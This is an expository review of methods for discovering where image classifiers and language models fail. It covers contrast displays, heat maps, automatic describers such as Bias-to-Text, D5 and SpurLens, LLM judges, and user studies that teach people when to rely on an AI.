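The features came from one network, so Singla and Feizi also tested ordinary classifiers by adding noise to the highlighted regions. For the class "drake", noise on a spurious region lowered one classifier's accuracy by more than 40%, while noise on parts of the bird lowered it by less than 5%. This is direct evidence that the classifier relies on the surroundings, although noise can disrupt it in other ways. They acknowledge that their approach may miss features that have no location in the image, such as gender.

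Another approach is to search the correct predictions for suspicious heat maps. Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Interest*, compare the region S that a heat map highlights with the region G that a person has marked as the object:

- object coverage = |G ∩ S| / |G|
- heat-map coverage = |G ∩ S| / |S|
- overall overlap = |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|

If a bird covers 1,000 pixels, the heat map highlights 800 and they share 80, the three values are 0.08, 0.10 and about 0.05. The classifier seems to be using the background. Combining these measures with whether the prediction was correct gives eight patterns:

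| Highlighted region | Correct prediction | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same as the object | The model's evidence matches a person's | The label may be ambiguous |
| Only part of the object | That part was enough | That part was not enough |
| The object and its surroundings | The context may have helped | The context may have misled the model |
| Almost entirely outside the object | The model may be right for the wrong reason | Something else distracted the model |

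Boggust and colleagues tried this with a dermatologist and a model that classified skin lesions. Sorting the pictures revealed many correct "benign" predictions for which the model had used artifacts outside the lesion. These artifacts appeared only in the dataset's benign pictures, so relying on them caused no errors there but could in a clinic. The dermatologist concluded, "I would discard the model." This was a 30-minute session with one person, and the method needs an outline of the object in every picture. Still, a contrast display would have put all those pictures on the correct side, and the dermatologist would have had no reason to question them.

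### Which display to use

Newer user studies have mostly addressed other questions. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) compares static and interactive versions of heat maps, concepts and example patches, but all 24 participants had academic or research affiliations. Carnemolla and colleagues asked 100 crowd workers whether generated pictures matched the regions that a classifier was using. Enouen and Galhotra explained the problem to people with an example of wolves and snow, then had them mark irrelevant concepts. None of these studies compared a contrast display with heat maps or similar examples, so the older results still have no direct retest. The older experiments used outdated classifiers, but telling colour from shape inside a highlighted region is difficult whatever the classifier's age.

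On the present evidence, the choice depends mainly on what the developer has and what kind of feature seems likely:

| Situation | Display to try first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Many labelled errors, and a pattern people can name | Contrast display | Misses reliance that has caused no errors |
| A small mark, such as a metal token in an X-ray | Heat map | Does not show which property of the region matters |
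| Long texts | Highlighted words | May miss patterns that depend on word order or meaning |
| Colour, lighting or style | Contrast display or altered copies | Altered copies may also change irrelevant features |
| One doubtful label on a familiar subject | Similar examples | Can make a wrong label look right |
| Few errors, but doubts about the model's evidence | Internal features, or correct predictions with heat maps outside the object | Takes more preparation and misses features without a location |

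Internal features also take longer to examine, so they are better for a planned audit than for a quick check by a volunteer. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), people took 25 minutes on average to work out what two internal features of a bird model responded to and to score more pictures for them. Clarify's participants spent under three minutes on each dataset.

Developers can also combine displays. Once someone has used a contrast display and written "trees", heat maps for a few of the errors would show whether the model responds to the trees or to the bird. If the heat maps highlight the bird, its pose or colouring may be a better explanation. If they highlight the trees, the next step is to edit the trees out. Showing the heat maps after the person has written a phrase is probably safer, since Shen and Huang's workers did worse when they saw heat maps before answering.

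## Dividing the work between people and automatic describers

With every display so far, a person has to put the pattern into words, but software can do that too. One program can caption the pictures, a language model can compare the captions, and CLIP can check the resulting phrases against the whole class. If an automatic describer finds the same misconceptions as people do, a developer has less reason to recruit anyone.

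### Keywords from captions

Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, introduced Bias-to-Text, which works on one true class at a time:

1. A captioning program writes a sentence about each picture that the classifier got wrong.
2. A second program extracts up to 20 keywords from the captions.
3. CLIP compares each keyword with the wrong and the correct predictions, and the program ranks the keywords by the difference.

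The score for a keyword a is

s(a) = sim(a, D_wrong) − sim(a, D_correct)

where sim(a, D) is the average CLIP similarity between the keyword and the pictures in the set D. For the 60 squares, "red" might have an average similarity of 0.26 with the 20 errors and 0.22 with the 40 correct predictions, which gives a score of 0.04. The captions of the errors also mention squares, so "square" will be among the keywords. But it fits both sets equally well, say at 0.28, so its score is 0. The subtraction thus does the job that the correct predictions do on a contrast display. Unlike Clarify's error score, this score uses no threshold, so it does not show how many pictures a keyword fits.

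These are some of Kim and colleagues' results, with scores apparently multiplied by 100:

| Class | Keyword | Score | Accuracy for the keyword | Accuracy on the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | "forest" | 2.12 | 61.5% | 75.6% |
| Waterbird | "species" | −0.05 | 74.2% | 75.6% |
| Landbird | "ocean" | 3.41 | 44.4% | 89.9% |
| Blond hair | "man" | 1.22 | 38.2% | 86.0% |
| Blond hair | "actress" | −1.28 | 83.3% | 86.0% |
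| Ant | "flower" | 1.03 | 20.9% | 30.0% |

A high-scoring keyword describes where the classifier fails, which is often the opposite of what it associates with the label. "Man" is the top keyword for blond hair because the classifier associates blond hair with women. Many of the ants on flowers were misclassified as bees.

"Forest" and "man" were the program's top keywords for their classes, and many of Clarify's participants got their best scores with much the same words. The classifiers were different, but the program seems to do about as well as the more successful participants on these two benchmarks. It also needs little computing time, taking about 30 minutes to caption 19,867 faces on one graphics card and under a minute for the remaining steps.

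Useless keywords may not matter much if the only aim is retraining. When Kim and colleagues added the useless keyword "face" to "man" and retrained, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 90.0%, compared with 90.4% for "man" alone, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

### Proposing differences and testing them

Bias-to-Text can only suggest words that appear in captions of the errors. A language model that reads examples from both sets can suggest longer and more abstract descriptions, such as "has an informal tone". It will also suggest many false ones, so these methods test every description on more data.

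Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, built such a system for text, called D5. The user supplies two collections of texts and a goal, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs. A language model reads samples from both collections and proposes 60 descriptions. A smaller model then judges whether each description h is true of individual texts. With T(h, x) for the certainty, from 0 to 1, that h is true of text x, the validity of a description is

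V(h) = (average of T over collection A) − (average of T over collection B)

This is the same subtraction as in Clarify's error score if A contains a model's errors, B contains its correct predictions, and every judgment is 0 or 1.

Two collections usually differ in several ways, and the goal tells the system which differences matter. Zhong and colleagues tested this on 300 artificial problems. In one, the texts in A were in English and mostly about sport, those in B were in French and mostly about art, and the user wanted to know how the topics differed. A system that answered "is in English" would be correct but no help. With GPT-4 proposing the descriptions, the system gave the right answer this often:

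| | With the goal | Without the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals tested | 27% | 15% |
| Proposals not tested | 8% | 5% |

An older model, text-davinci-003, reached only 12% with both the goal and the tests, so the strength of the proposing model matters a lot. On real problems, the researchers rated 79% of text-davinci-003's proposals relevant when it had the goal and 52% when it did not.

The automatic tests can exaggerate a difference. Zhong and colleagues compared texts that only one of two language classifiers got right with texts that only the other got right. One set more often had an informal tone. The checking model gave this difference a validity of 0.24, while crowd workers who judged a sample of the texts put it at 0.08.

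*Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to pictures. Its system, VisDiff, captions 20 random pictures from each set and asks GPT-4 for differences between the two groups of captions. It repeats this with other samples, then uses CLIP to rank all the proposed descriptions on the full sets. A description ranks higher the more likely it is that a random picture from the first set fits it better than a random picture from the second.

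On 50 pairs of image sets that differed subtly, such as people practising yoga and people meditating in the mountains, VisDiff's first answer was right 61% of the time, and one of its first five was right 80% of the time. Each set contained only one kind of picture, whereas a model's errors are usually a mixture. When Dunlap and colleagues swapped about 30% of the pictures between the sets, the first answer was still right 49% of the time. A perfect matcher would give the right description an error score of about 0.4 on such a mixture, so the method can still work when a model's errors are fairly mixed.

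They also ran VisDiff on the errors of two ImageNet classifiers, and it described the errors as more often showing "people interacting with objects". A separate program then found the pictures with people. In classes that had roughly as many pictures with people as without, both classifiers were less accurate when people were present, at 67.2% against 70.0% for one and 68.8% against 72.3% for the other. The description was right, but a gap of about three points would hardly justify retraining.

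### People against Bias-to-Text

Lee and colleagues compared their phrases for 31 ImageNet classes with the output of Bias-to-Text. Their phrase for a class was never the program's top keyword, and it was among the top ten for only five classes. The classifier was 45.2% accurate on pictures matching the top keywords and 21.1% accurate on pictures matching the researchers' phrases, so the researchers had found much harder groups.

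Some keywords were also based on very few pictures. For the class "spotlight", seven of the top ten keywords applied to three pictures or fewer, and the top keyword, "street lamp", applied to only one. For "bighorn", a wild sheep, the top keyword was "goat", which nearly describes the class itself.

Lee and colleagues say that the comparison is not like for like, and there are several reasons to think it favours the people:

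- The people were the researchers who had designed Clarify, so the result says nothing direct about non-experts.
- They had ten keywords from a similar program on screen, and such keywords had also helped to choose which classes they inspected.
- The accuracy figures use only the program's top keyword for each class, while the researchers could look at the pictures and try several phrases.
- The 31 classes are those in which the researchers had found something. Classes where only the program succeeded could not enter the comparison.

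The researchers and the program probably agreed more often than the count of five matches suggests. For "academic gown", the researchers wrote "many people in robes", and the program's list included "graduates" and "graduation ceremony", which describe much the same scenes.

The groups are tiny partly because the analysis used 50 validation pictures per class. Kim and colleagues ran their ImageNet analysis on the training pictures, about 1,300 per class, which they could do because their classifier had not been trained on them. A word that appears in one caption out of 50 would appear in about 26 out of 1,300. With a small validation set, a developer could discard keywords that appear in fewer than, say, five captions.

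In at least one class, the program's answer looks better than the researchers'. For "rifle", the researchers wrote "wooden barrel", which describes a type of rifle. The program's top keyword was "person", and the classifier got only two of the 14 pictures with that keyword right. A person holding the rifle is a more plausible spurious feature because the person is part of the surroundings.

The comparison is good evidence that experts who can see a program's suggestions do better than the program's first answer, but it doesn't show that people without those suggestions would. The captioning program is also several years old, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with a current model.

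### Newer describers

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, start from general knowledge instead of a model's errors. Their program looks for misleading cues in models that answer questions about pictures:

1. GPT-4 lists 32 things that often appear with an object, such as a road with a fire hydrant. Further questions to GPT-4 remove parts of the object and things that are hard to detect.
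2. A detection program scores every picture for each remaining cue and ranks the pictures.
3. The model under test sees the 50 or 100 highest-ranked and lowest-ranked pictures and answers three versions of the question whether the object is there.
4. The program subtracts the share of "yes" answers without the cue from the share with it, and reports the cue with the largest gap.

The researchers ran this on pictures that contain the object and on pictures that do not. These are the average shares of "yes" answers on a large collection of everyday photographs:

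| Model | Object present, with cue | Object present, without cue | Object absent, with cue | Object absent, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |

Even Qwen3.5, the newest of the five (February 2026), has gaps, though they are the smallest. The figures are somewhat inflated because the program picks the largest of many gaps, but a comparison with a random baseline suggests that luck does not explain them. People who checked a sample of the detector's output agreed with it 90% to 93% of the time.

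The gap for objects that are present could arise because the objects are harder to see in pictures without the cue. A hydrant in a warehouse, for example, may be smaller or partly hidden. But this cannot explain why models report absent objects more often when the cue is there. Hosseini and colleagues also tested three of the models after deleting the parts of each picture that showed the object. Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 35.3% of the pictures with the cue and 15.1% of those without. The deletions make the pictures unnatural, which probably raises both figures, but the difference is fairly direct evidence that the model relies on the surroundings.

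SpurLens can only find cues that GPT-4 suggests. GPT-4 is likely to suggest a road beside a hydrant, but not a copyright tag that happens to appear on one photographer's portraits, and the filter removes cues such as sunlight. People could find both of these missed cues by looking at a page of errors. But SpurLens needs no errors to start from, so it can suggest cues that nobody would notice on a contrast display because the validation set has too few counterexamples.

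Other recent systems also work without a person's help. SAIA, the agent by Li and colleagues that generates pictures to test its own explanations, can test and revise them for up to ten rounds. UNMASK does something similar for text. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, train a program to ask questions that a model will get wrong, adapting to the model's earlier answers. They argue that people who search by hand notice prominent objects and overlook subtle details, as Lee and colleagues also saw some of their participants do. But a wrong answer about how many cups are on a table may just mean that the model counts badly, so someone or something still has to work out which failures are misconceptions.

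### What is left for people

A describer can find that the keyword "bee" separates the errors in ImageNet's "fly" class from the correct predictions. Kim and colleagues looked at the pictures and saw bees, so the labels were wrong and the classifier was right. Retraining on that keyword would have taught the classifier to call bees flies. A keyword scores equally high whether it points to a bad label, a rare variety or a spurious feature. Telling these apart requires knowing what belongs to the class, and almost anyone knows this for flies and bees. Current models also have this knowledge and could make a first pass. But sometimes what belongs to a class depends on how the classifier should behave, and its owners or users have to decide that.

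Specialist subjects also need people who know enough to judge whether the automatic descriptions are right. When Kim and colleagues tried Bias-to-Text on chest X-rays, it produced nonsense captions such as "broken nose". Newer models may describe X-rays much better, but a developer without medical training could not tell whether they had. Zhong and colleagues had the same problem with their human judges, crowd workers who could not reliably say whether a drug user's report mentioned psychedelics.

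People also have to decide which failures matter. In photographs of homes around the world, an ImageNet classifier recognised 60.7% of the wardrobes but none of those whose captions mentioned a "cave". Wardrobes in poorer homes often stood in dark rooms, and one of the misclassified pictures came from a Tanzanian household living on $32 a month. An aid organisation could not ignore this failure, though a company that sells furniture in Sweden might. Measuring accuracy cannot settle which failures matter, but the D5 results suggest that a describer becomes more useful once somebody tells it what they care about.

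### Who proposes and who selects

Researchers have tried several ways of sharing the work:

| Who proposes | Who selects or tests | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | A program scores the phrases | Clarify's user trial | Many useful phrases, with large differences between people |
| A program suggests, experts write | The same experts, using the error score | Clarify on ImageNet | Phrases for 31 of 100 classes |
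| A program, given a person's goal | A program, with people judging a sample | D5 | More relevant proposals than without a goal |
| A program finds internal features | Crowd workers say whether each belongs to the object | Salient ImageNet | 160 of 1,160 features lay outside the main object |
| A language model | People, then a test on generated pictures | SpuriVerse | 124 misleading features from 11,225 errors |
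| A language model | A program | SpurLens | Large gaps in all five models |

SpuriVerse, a question set by Yang and colleagues, shows most clearly what each step adds. GPT-4o first examined its own 11,225 errors and attributed 1,717 of them to a misleading feature. Human reviewers agreed with only 194 of these (11%) and reworded the feature where necessary. The researchers then generated ten pictures with each feature and ten without, and kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models did at least 30 points worse on the pictures with the feature.

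The reviewers rejected about nine in ten of the model's suggestions, and the test rejected about a third of those the reviewers had accepted. Even careful reviewers of specific suggestions will let through features that don't have the expected effect. The test is fairly lenient. If a model were right 70% of the time in both groups, chance alone would produce a 30-point difference in about one case in nine, and each feature could pass on any of three models. Nobody reviewed the 9,508 errors that GPT-4o had set aside, so the number of misconceptions among them is unknown.

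These figures come from GPT-4o, and a current model would probably make fewer bad suggestions. Reviewing suggestions is also easier for non-experts than inventing phrases. The crowd workers who judged internal features only had to say whether something was part of the object, not decide how general a phrase should be.

People may stop looking for anything that is not on the program's list. Lee and colleagues mostly wrote their own phrases despite seeing suggestions, but they knew what they were looking for, and a newcomer might just pick the top keyword. An interface could avoid this by asking for the person's own phrase before showing the program's keywords and the number of pictures supporting each. No study has yet compared the two orders on the same classes. The better order may well depend on the subject. For everyday photographs, a program will probably suggest most of the candidates,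 and people can spend their time rejecting bad ones. For the X-rays, the radiographer has to suggest phrases first because the captions were useless.

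## Applying the method to language models

A language model takes a text, called a prompt, and writes a reply. People ask these models to summarise documents, plan holidays or analyse sales figures, so a reply can be wrong in many more ways than a label. Comparing a model's successes with its failures still makes sense, but somebody has to decide what the examples should have in common and which replies count as failures.

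### Comparing replies to the same kind of prompt

Each of Clarify's pages shows pictures with the same true class, but an open-ended prompt has no true class and may have thousands of acceptable replies. If a page showed a random mix of prompts, the good replies might mostly be recipes and the bad ones mostly tax advice. A viewer would write "tax", which is a useful warning but doesn't explain what goes wrong within that topic.

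The nearest substitute for a class is a single task. Suppose a model solves word problems about shopping and tends to add up every number, whether or not the question calls for it. Most of the problems it got right would need every number, while many of those it got wrong would contain an extra one, such as the shopkeeper's age. A viewer might describe the incorrect ones as "problems with a number you don't need". A developer could check this by deleting the shopkeeper's age and seeing whether the answer becomes correct. This edit is much easier than editing a photograph.

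Most of Clarify's steps have a counterpart of this kind:

| Step | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Choose examples | One true class | One task |
| Separate right from wrong | Compare the output with the label | Use an answer key, a program or a judge |
| Describe the difference | A feature of the picture | A feature of the prompt or the reply |
| Find matching examples | CLIP similarity | A language model reads each text |
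| Check reliance | Edit the picture | Rewrite the prompt |
| Use the description | Retrain the last layer | Change the instructions, retrain, or warn users |

The error score needs no change, since it depends only on which examples the model got wrong and which match the description. But a language model may answer the same prompt correctly one time and wrongly the next, so it helps to run each prompt several times.

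A description of the prompts, such as "problems with an extra number", can warn people before they ask, but they can use a description of the replies, such as "no sources", only once the model has answered.

Reading text also takes longer than looking at a photograph. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, timed people as they worked with an AI's help. People took an average of 7.8 seconds to decide whether a blurred road photograph showed a traffic light, and 23.6 seconds to answer a multiple-choice question with the AI's answer and a one-sentence explanation on screen. Answering 60 such questions would take almost 24 minutes, and replies of several paragraphs would take even longer. Summaries may therefore be more useful for text than for photographs, as they were for web pages in the FeatureInsight experiment.

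### Deciding which replies are wrong

For multiple-choice questions and much of mathematics, an answer key can separate right from wrong. Other replies need a judge, which is often another language model. Yehudai, Eden and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, built an error-analysis tool around such a judge:

1. The judge reads each prompt and reply, writes a short critique and gives a score.
2. A second program groups the critiques of imperfect replies into recurring issues.
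3. It links each critique to the issues it fits and counts them.
4. A dashboard lists the issues. Users can filter the replies by issue or score, and see how common each issue is in their selection and in the whole set.

On school word problems, for instance, the judge found no issue in 78.4% of the answers from the model Mixtral 8x7B and calculation errors in 13.2%. A developer can learn from these figures what kind of mistake to expect but not which problems lead to it. Yehudai and colleagues acknowledge that the tool does not identify causes.

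The results also depend heavily on the judge's instructions. GPT-4o found no issue in 51.9% of Mixtral's replies to technical support questions when it had general instructions, but in only 18.5% when it had criteria written for the task. On a contrast display, the share of replies shown as incorrect would have risen from 48% to 82% without any change in the model. Viewers may also mistake the judge's misconceptions for the model's. If the judge favours long replies, it will mark too many short ones as incorrect, and a viewer who describes the incorrect replies as "short" will have described the judge's fault.

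CLEAR's 12 test users were AI practitioners and researchers, including seven application developers and three business analysts. They rated it 4.25 out of 5 for saving time and 3.83 for trustworthiness, though some found its descriptions of issues vague. These ratings show that specialists liked the tool, but nobody measured whether they understood the models' faults better after using it.

AI judges can also miss a specific error in an otherwise good reply. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in replies to difficult prompts. In one example, they changed an instruction for deleting inactive accounts from a database into one for deleting all accounts. A model then tried to improve each reply, once with a user's comment about the error and once without.

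The researchers took the cases where only the version with the comment had fixed the error, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro judge which version was better or declare a tie. It chose the corrected version 80.9% of the time when a small model had made the revisions, but only 54.6% of the time when a larger model had. For complaints from real conversations, the figures were 54% and 34%. Those two are less certain because an AI judge also decided whether the complaint had been resolved, and its decisions agreed only weakly with a human annotator's.

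In a further test, the larger model acted as the judge and picked the corrected reply in 87.7% of cases where it could have fixed the error without the comment, and in 72.2% of cases where it had needed the comment. An AI judge is therefore more likely to group a bad reply with the correct ones when models have trouble noticing the error.

Non-experts may not be able to fill this gap. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) covers advice for people whose abusers use technology against them. Participants' ratings did not differ significantly between replies that experts considered perfect and those that experts considered flawed. Participants rated how confident people would feel following the advice and how hard it would be to follow, not whether it was correct. But someone who feels equally confident about good and bad advice is unlikely to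 tell them apart reliably.

### Failures that users do not report

Developers who rely on users' complaints to collect bad replies seem likely to miss most failures. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) analysed 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. An AI annotator, Claude Opus 4.6, found failures in 62,557 of them. In 79% of these, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. The failures were visible in 12% and mixed in 9%.

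This is partly because 63% of the conversations had only one prompt and one reply, so the user sent no later message that could contain a complaint. In longer conversations, 50% of failures had no overt sign. Common types included replies that served a different goal from the user's and wrong answers that the model gave confidently and the user accepted.

Visible failures were especially associated with software development, where people can run the code and see it break. A set of errors collected from complaints would therefore overrepresent mistakes that users can easily detect. To find the others, a developer has to check a random sample of replies, including those nobody complained about.

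The 79% depends on the AI annotator's judgment. Opus 4.6 and a second model, GPT-5.4, agreed on 94% of conversations when both worked from the same short report of signals, such as "user expresses frustration". When they read the conversations themselves, they agreed on 86%. Neither figure measures how often a person would agree with them.

Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single prompts to four newer models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this was almost inevitable because the people who wrote the prompts never saw the new replies. The lower failure rate is more informative, because it means that developers will have fewer errors to compare, and that users will see errors less often and may be less prepared for them.

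### Teaching people where a model fails

Most people who use a language model cannot retrain it, but they can learn when not to use it. Mozannar and colleagues built a system that finds groups of similar examples where people trust an AI too much or too little. It describes each group in words and teaches the descriptions to new users.

In each lesson, the person first answers an example from one group, with the AI's answer available. They find out whether they and the AI were right, then see a description of the whole group, advice on whether to use the AI there, the accuracy of people and of the AI, and a gallery of examples. After the last lesson, they repeat the ones they got wrong.

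The researchers recruited participants on Prolific and tested the lessons on the road photographs and on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. An object detector helped with the photographs and GPT-3.5-turbo with the exam questions. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| People alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
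| People with the AI, no lessons | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| People with the AI, after lessons | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| People with the AI and on-screen advice, no lessons | 81.4 | 69.8 |

The lessons significantly improved accuracy on the photographs (p = 0.042 after correction for several tests) but made no difference on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's explanations already helped people because the explanations often expressed uncertainty. Another possible reason they give is the wide gap between the AI's accuracy and people's.

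That gap limits what any lesson could achieve. Suppose a taught pattern covers a fifth of the questions, and on these the AI is right 40% of the time and people 50%. Someone who learned the pattern perfectly and always ignored the AI on those questions would gain ten points on them, or two points overall. The standard error of each group's average was about 1.7 points, so the experiment could easily have missed such a gain.

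In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, participants wrote their own descriptions of the groups. Only half described the groups accurately, and those who did then performed significantly better than the rest. Good descriptions therefore seem to help, but many people need assistance to find them, so the system writes them automatically.

### Describing errors with and without correct answers

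Stringham and colleagues re-examined this negative result for language models. They first checked whether there were any failure patterns to teach, using two labelled question sets. MMLU labels each question by subject, and MathCAMPS labels 4,900 school maths problems by 49 skills, such as solving linear equations. They counted a subject or skill as a known failure pattern if its error ratio, described earlier, was at least 0.5.

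Such patterns existed, but the share of errors they covered varied widely. On the MMLU maths questions, every subject counted as a pattern, so the patterns covered all of GPT-3.5-turbo's errors. On the health questions, two subjects covered 36.7%. On MathCAMPS, GPT-3.5-turbo had five patterns, which covered 37.6% of its errors, and GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2%. So there may be less to teach people about the errors of better models, at least in terms of broad skills like these.

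The researchers then tested whether automatic methods could rediscover the patterns. In one method, GPT-4o read only the questions that the model had got wrong and described what they had in common. Another was D5, the system that proposes differences between two sets of texts and tests them, here with errors in one set and correct answers in the other. A scoring model rated how well the closest description matched each known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect):

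| Questions and model tested | Known patterns | Errors alone | Errors and correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathCAMPS, GPT-4o | 1 | 3.00 | 2.67 |
| MathCAMPS, GPT-3.5-turbo | 5 | 3.67 | 2.40 |
| MathCAMPS, Claude Sonnet | 7 | 2.86 | 3.29 |
| MathCAMPS, Claude Opus | 4 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
| MathCAMPS, Claude Haiku | 7 | 3.66 | 3.43 |
| MMLU maths, GPT-3.5-turbo | 5 | 4.47 | 2.93 |
| MMLU health, GPT-3.5-turbo | 2 | 3.50 | 2.83 |

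The methods scored higher with errors alone in six of the seven settings, and in all seven when they also received the tested model's written reasoning. This seems to be evidence against showing correct answers.

The way the researchers defined a known pattern explains at least part of the result. If a test had 100 questions each on algebra, geometry and statistics, and the model got 40 wrong in every subject, the ratio of errors to correct answers would be 0.67 for each, so all three would count as known patterns. But each subject would also make up a third of the errors and a third of the correct answers, so a method that looks for differences between the two should report none of them. A method that lists the topics of the errors would score perfectly. The MMLU maths questions, where errors alone had its largest lead, come close to this situation because all five subjects counted as known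 patterns.

The scoring also doesn't directly penalize false patterns, though correct answers should help mainly by ruling these out. Correct answers were not the only difference between the methods, and D5's lower scores may come partly from its testing step.

Mozannar and colleagues got a different result when they tested contrast within a single method. They gave a language model captions of photographs that all contained the same object, such as an apple, and asked it to name the object. Given only those captions, it answered "fruit", but when it was also given captions from outside the group, it answered "apple". Over many objects, contrast improved all four measures of accuracy, but each gain was either smaller than the margin of error or not much larger. The contrast in this test came from unrelated pictures rather than from correct answers to similar questions.

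Neither experiment settles whether people should see correct answers alongside the errors. GPT-4o could process every error at once and had probably learned in training what school maths problems usually contain. A person reads perhaps a dozen errors and may have no idea how common fractions are in the rest of the test, so seeing correct answers could still prevent a mistake like blaming grass for the misclassified zebras.

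### Twenty people before and after a lesson

In their user study, Stringham and colleagues measured whether people could tell when to use the model, rather than whether they answered the questions correctly. Someone may know that a model is bad at statistics and still be unable to solve a statistics problem alone. Their combined accuracy with the model would then not show what they had learned.

Twenty people read 20 multiple-choice questions and recorded for each whether they would use the AI, would not use it or were uncertain. They then learned descriptions of GPT-3.5-turbo's strengths and weaknesses from the study by Mozannar and colleagues, and judged the same questions again in a random order. Eighteen of the 20 people improved (p = 0.0009). The average rose by 0.88 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which researchers usually consider a large effect. People without graduate-level training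 in computer science gained 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.11 for the others.

The average hides large differences between subjects:

| Subject | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Questions that fit no taught description | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| Sociology | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Elementary mathematics | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| High school computer science | 0.33 | 0.33 |
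| High school statistics | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Machine learning | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Moral scenarios | 0.64 | 0.12 |

People had learned that the model does well on questions "related to sociology", and many probably assumed that this included moral scenarios. Before the lesson, they expected the model to fail on 16 of the moral questions they saw, and afterwards on only three. The taught descriptions mentioned none of the subjects where accuracy fell. With Clarify, CLIP may match a phrase to the wrong pictures. Here people did the matching, and they applied broad descriptions to subjects that those descriptions did not fit. A lesson that included near misses, such as a moral question beside a sociology question, might have prevented some of these mistakes.

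The study marked people's choices against the taught rules, not against the model's actual answer to each question. This matters most for the five questions that fitted no description, where the expected choice was apparently "uncertain". Nobody had a reason to prefer that choice before the lesson. If scores were averages over all 20 questions, a rise from 0 to 0.63 on these five would add about 0.16, most of the average gain. People learned and applied much of what the lesson taught, but it is less clear how much better they became at predicting the model.

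The study also had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same questions twice. The participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends, because an attempt to recruit crowd workers had failed. In a pilot with six crowd workers, some gave nonsensical reasons or misunderstood the task. Even after rewriting the instructions, the researchers trusted only two of six participants to have understood the task. Many non-experts might have the same difficulty using an interface without someone there to explain it.

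Asking people how confident they feel would be a poor substitute for testing their predictions. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer altered versions of a question. Reading the model's explanation of its original answer raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

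### Business users checking an AI's analysis

People may know the subject well and still miss errors in a long reply. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development to find flaws in eight analyses of a television company's sales. None had professional experience in programming or data science. A language model had written and run the code for each analysis, and the participants read a plain-English account of the methods and results. Every task came with a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three best performers earned a bonus.

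Participants found many valid flaws, but none that all of them noticed, and everyone missed some that could have led to bad decisions. Several of the missed flaws could be spotted without technical knowledge. For example, most of these marketing and sales staff didn't notice that an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays. Participants noticed explicit mistakes more often than omissions, and nobody named any of the factors that the AI should have added to its sales forecast.

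A second survey, with 18 new participants, tested two changes to the layout. One divided the account into clear steps, and the other also listed two alternatives for each step. The steps helped most clearly on a task about finding the best price between $800 and $1,200, where the AI had tested only $1,000. Five of ten people noticed this in the original text, compared with eight of nine in the version with steps and four of nine in the version that added alternatives. On four other tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws. The groups are too small for firm conclusions, but extra material can evidently distract people from a simple mistake.

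Each participant judged one analysis at a time, with no good analysis beside it. A contrast display could help most with omissions, because a missing step is easier to notice when a similar analysis includes it. A page might show several of the model's correct analyses of sales peaks, which all account for holidays, beside several that ignore them. Virk and Liu did not test such a display, and somebody would first have to identify the good analyses.

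Such silent errors still occur with newer models. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on building interactive tools for business questions. Depending on the model, 35.5% to 81.9% of the tools that ran had at least one part that did not fit the question. The controls worked and the numbers changed, so nothing on screen showed the error. The same error often recurred when models independently built tools for the same question, and a page of examples can reveal errors that recur.

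### Recent interfaces that show successes and failures

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults both successes and failures of an AI tool that draws diagrams. Before seeing each of ten attempts, participants guessed whether it would succeed. One, three or five attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid money for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning $0.50 for each success.

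The more failures people had seen, the less they bid, with averages of $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21. Average bids did not differ significantly between people who saw failures on simple diagrams ($0.23) and those who saw them on complex ones ($0.25). People may still have noticed the pattern. Someone who had learned that the tool fails on simple diagrams should bid less for those and more for complex ones, and the two changes could cancel out in the average. Separate averages for simple and complex diagrams would better test what people learned.

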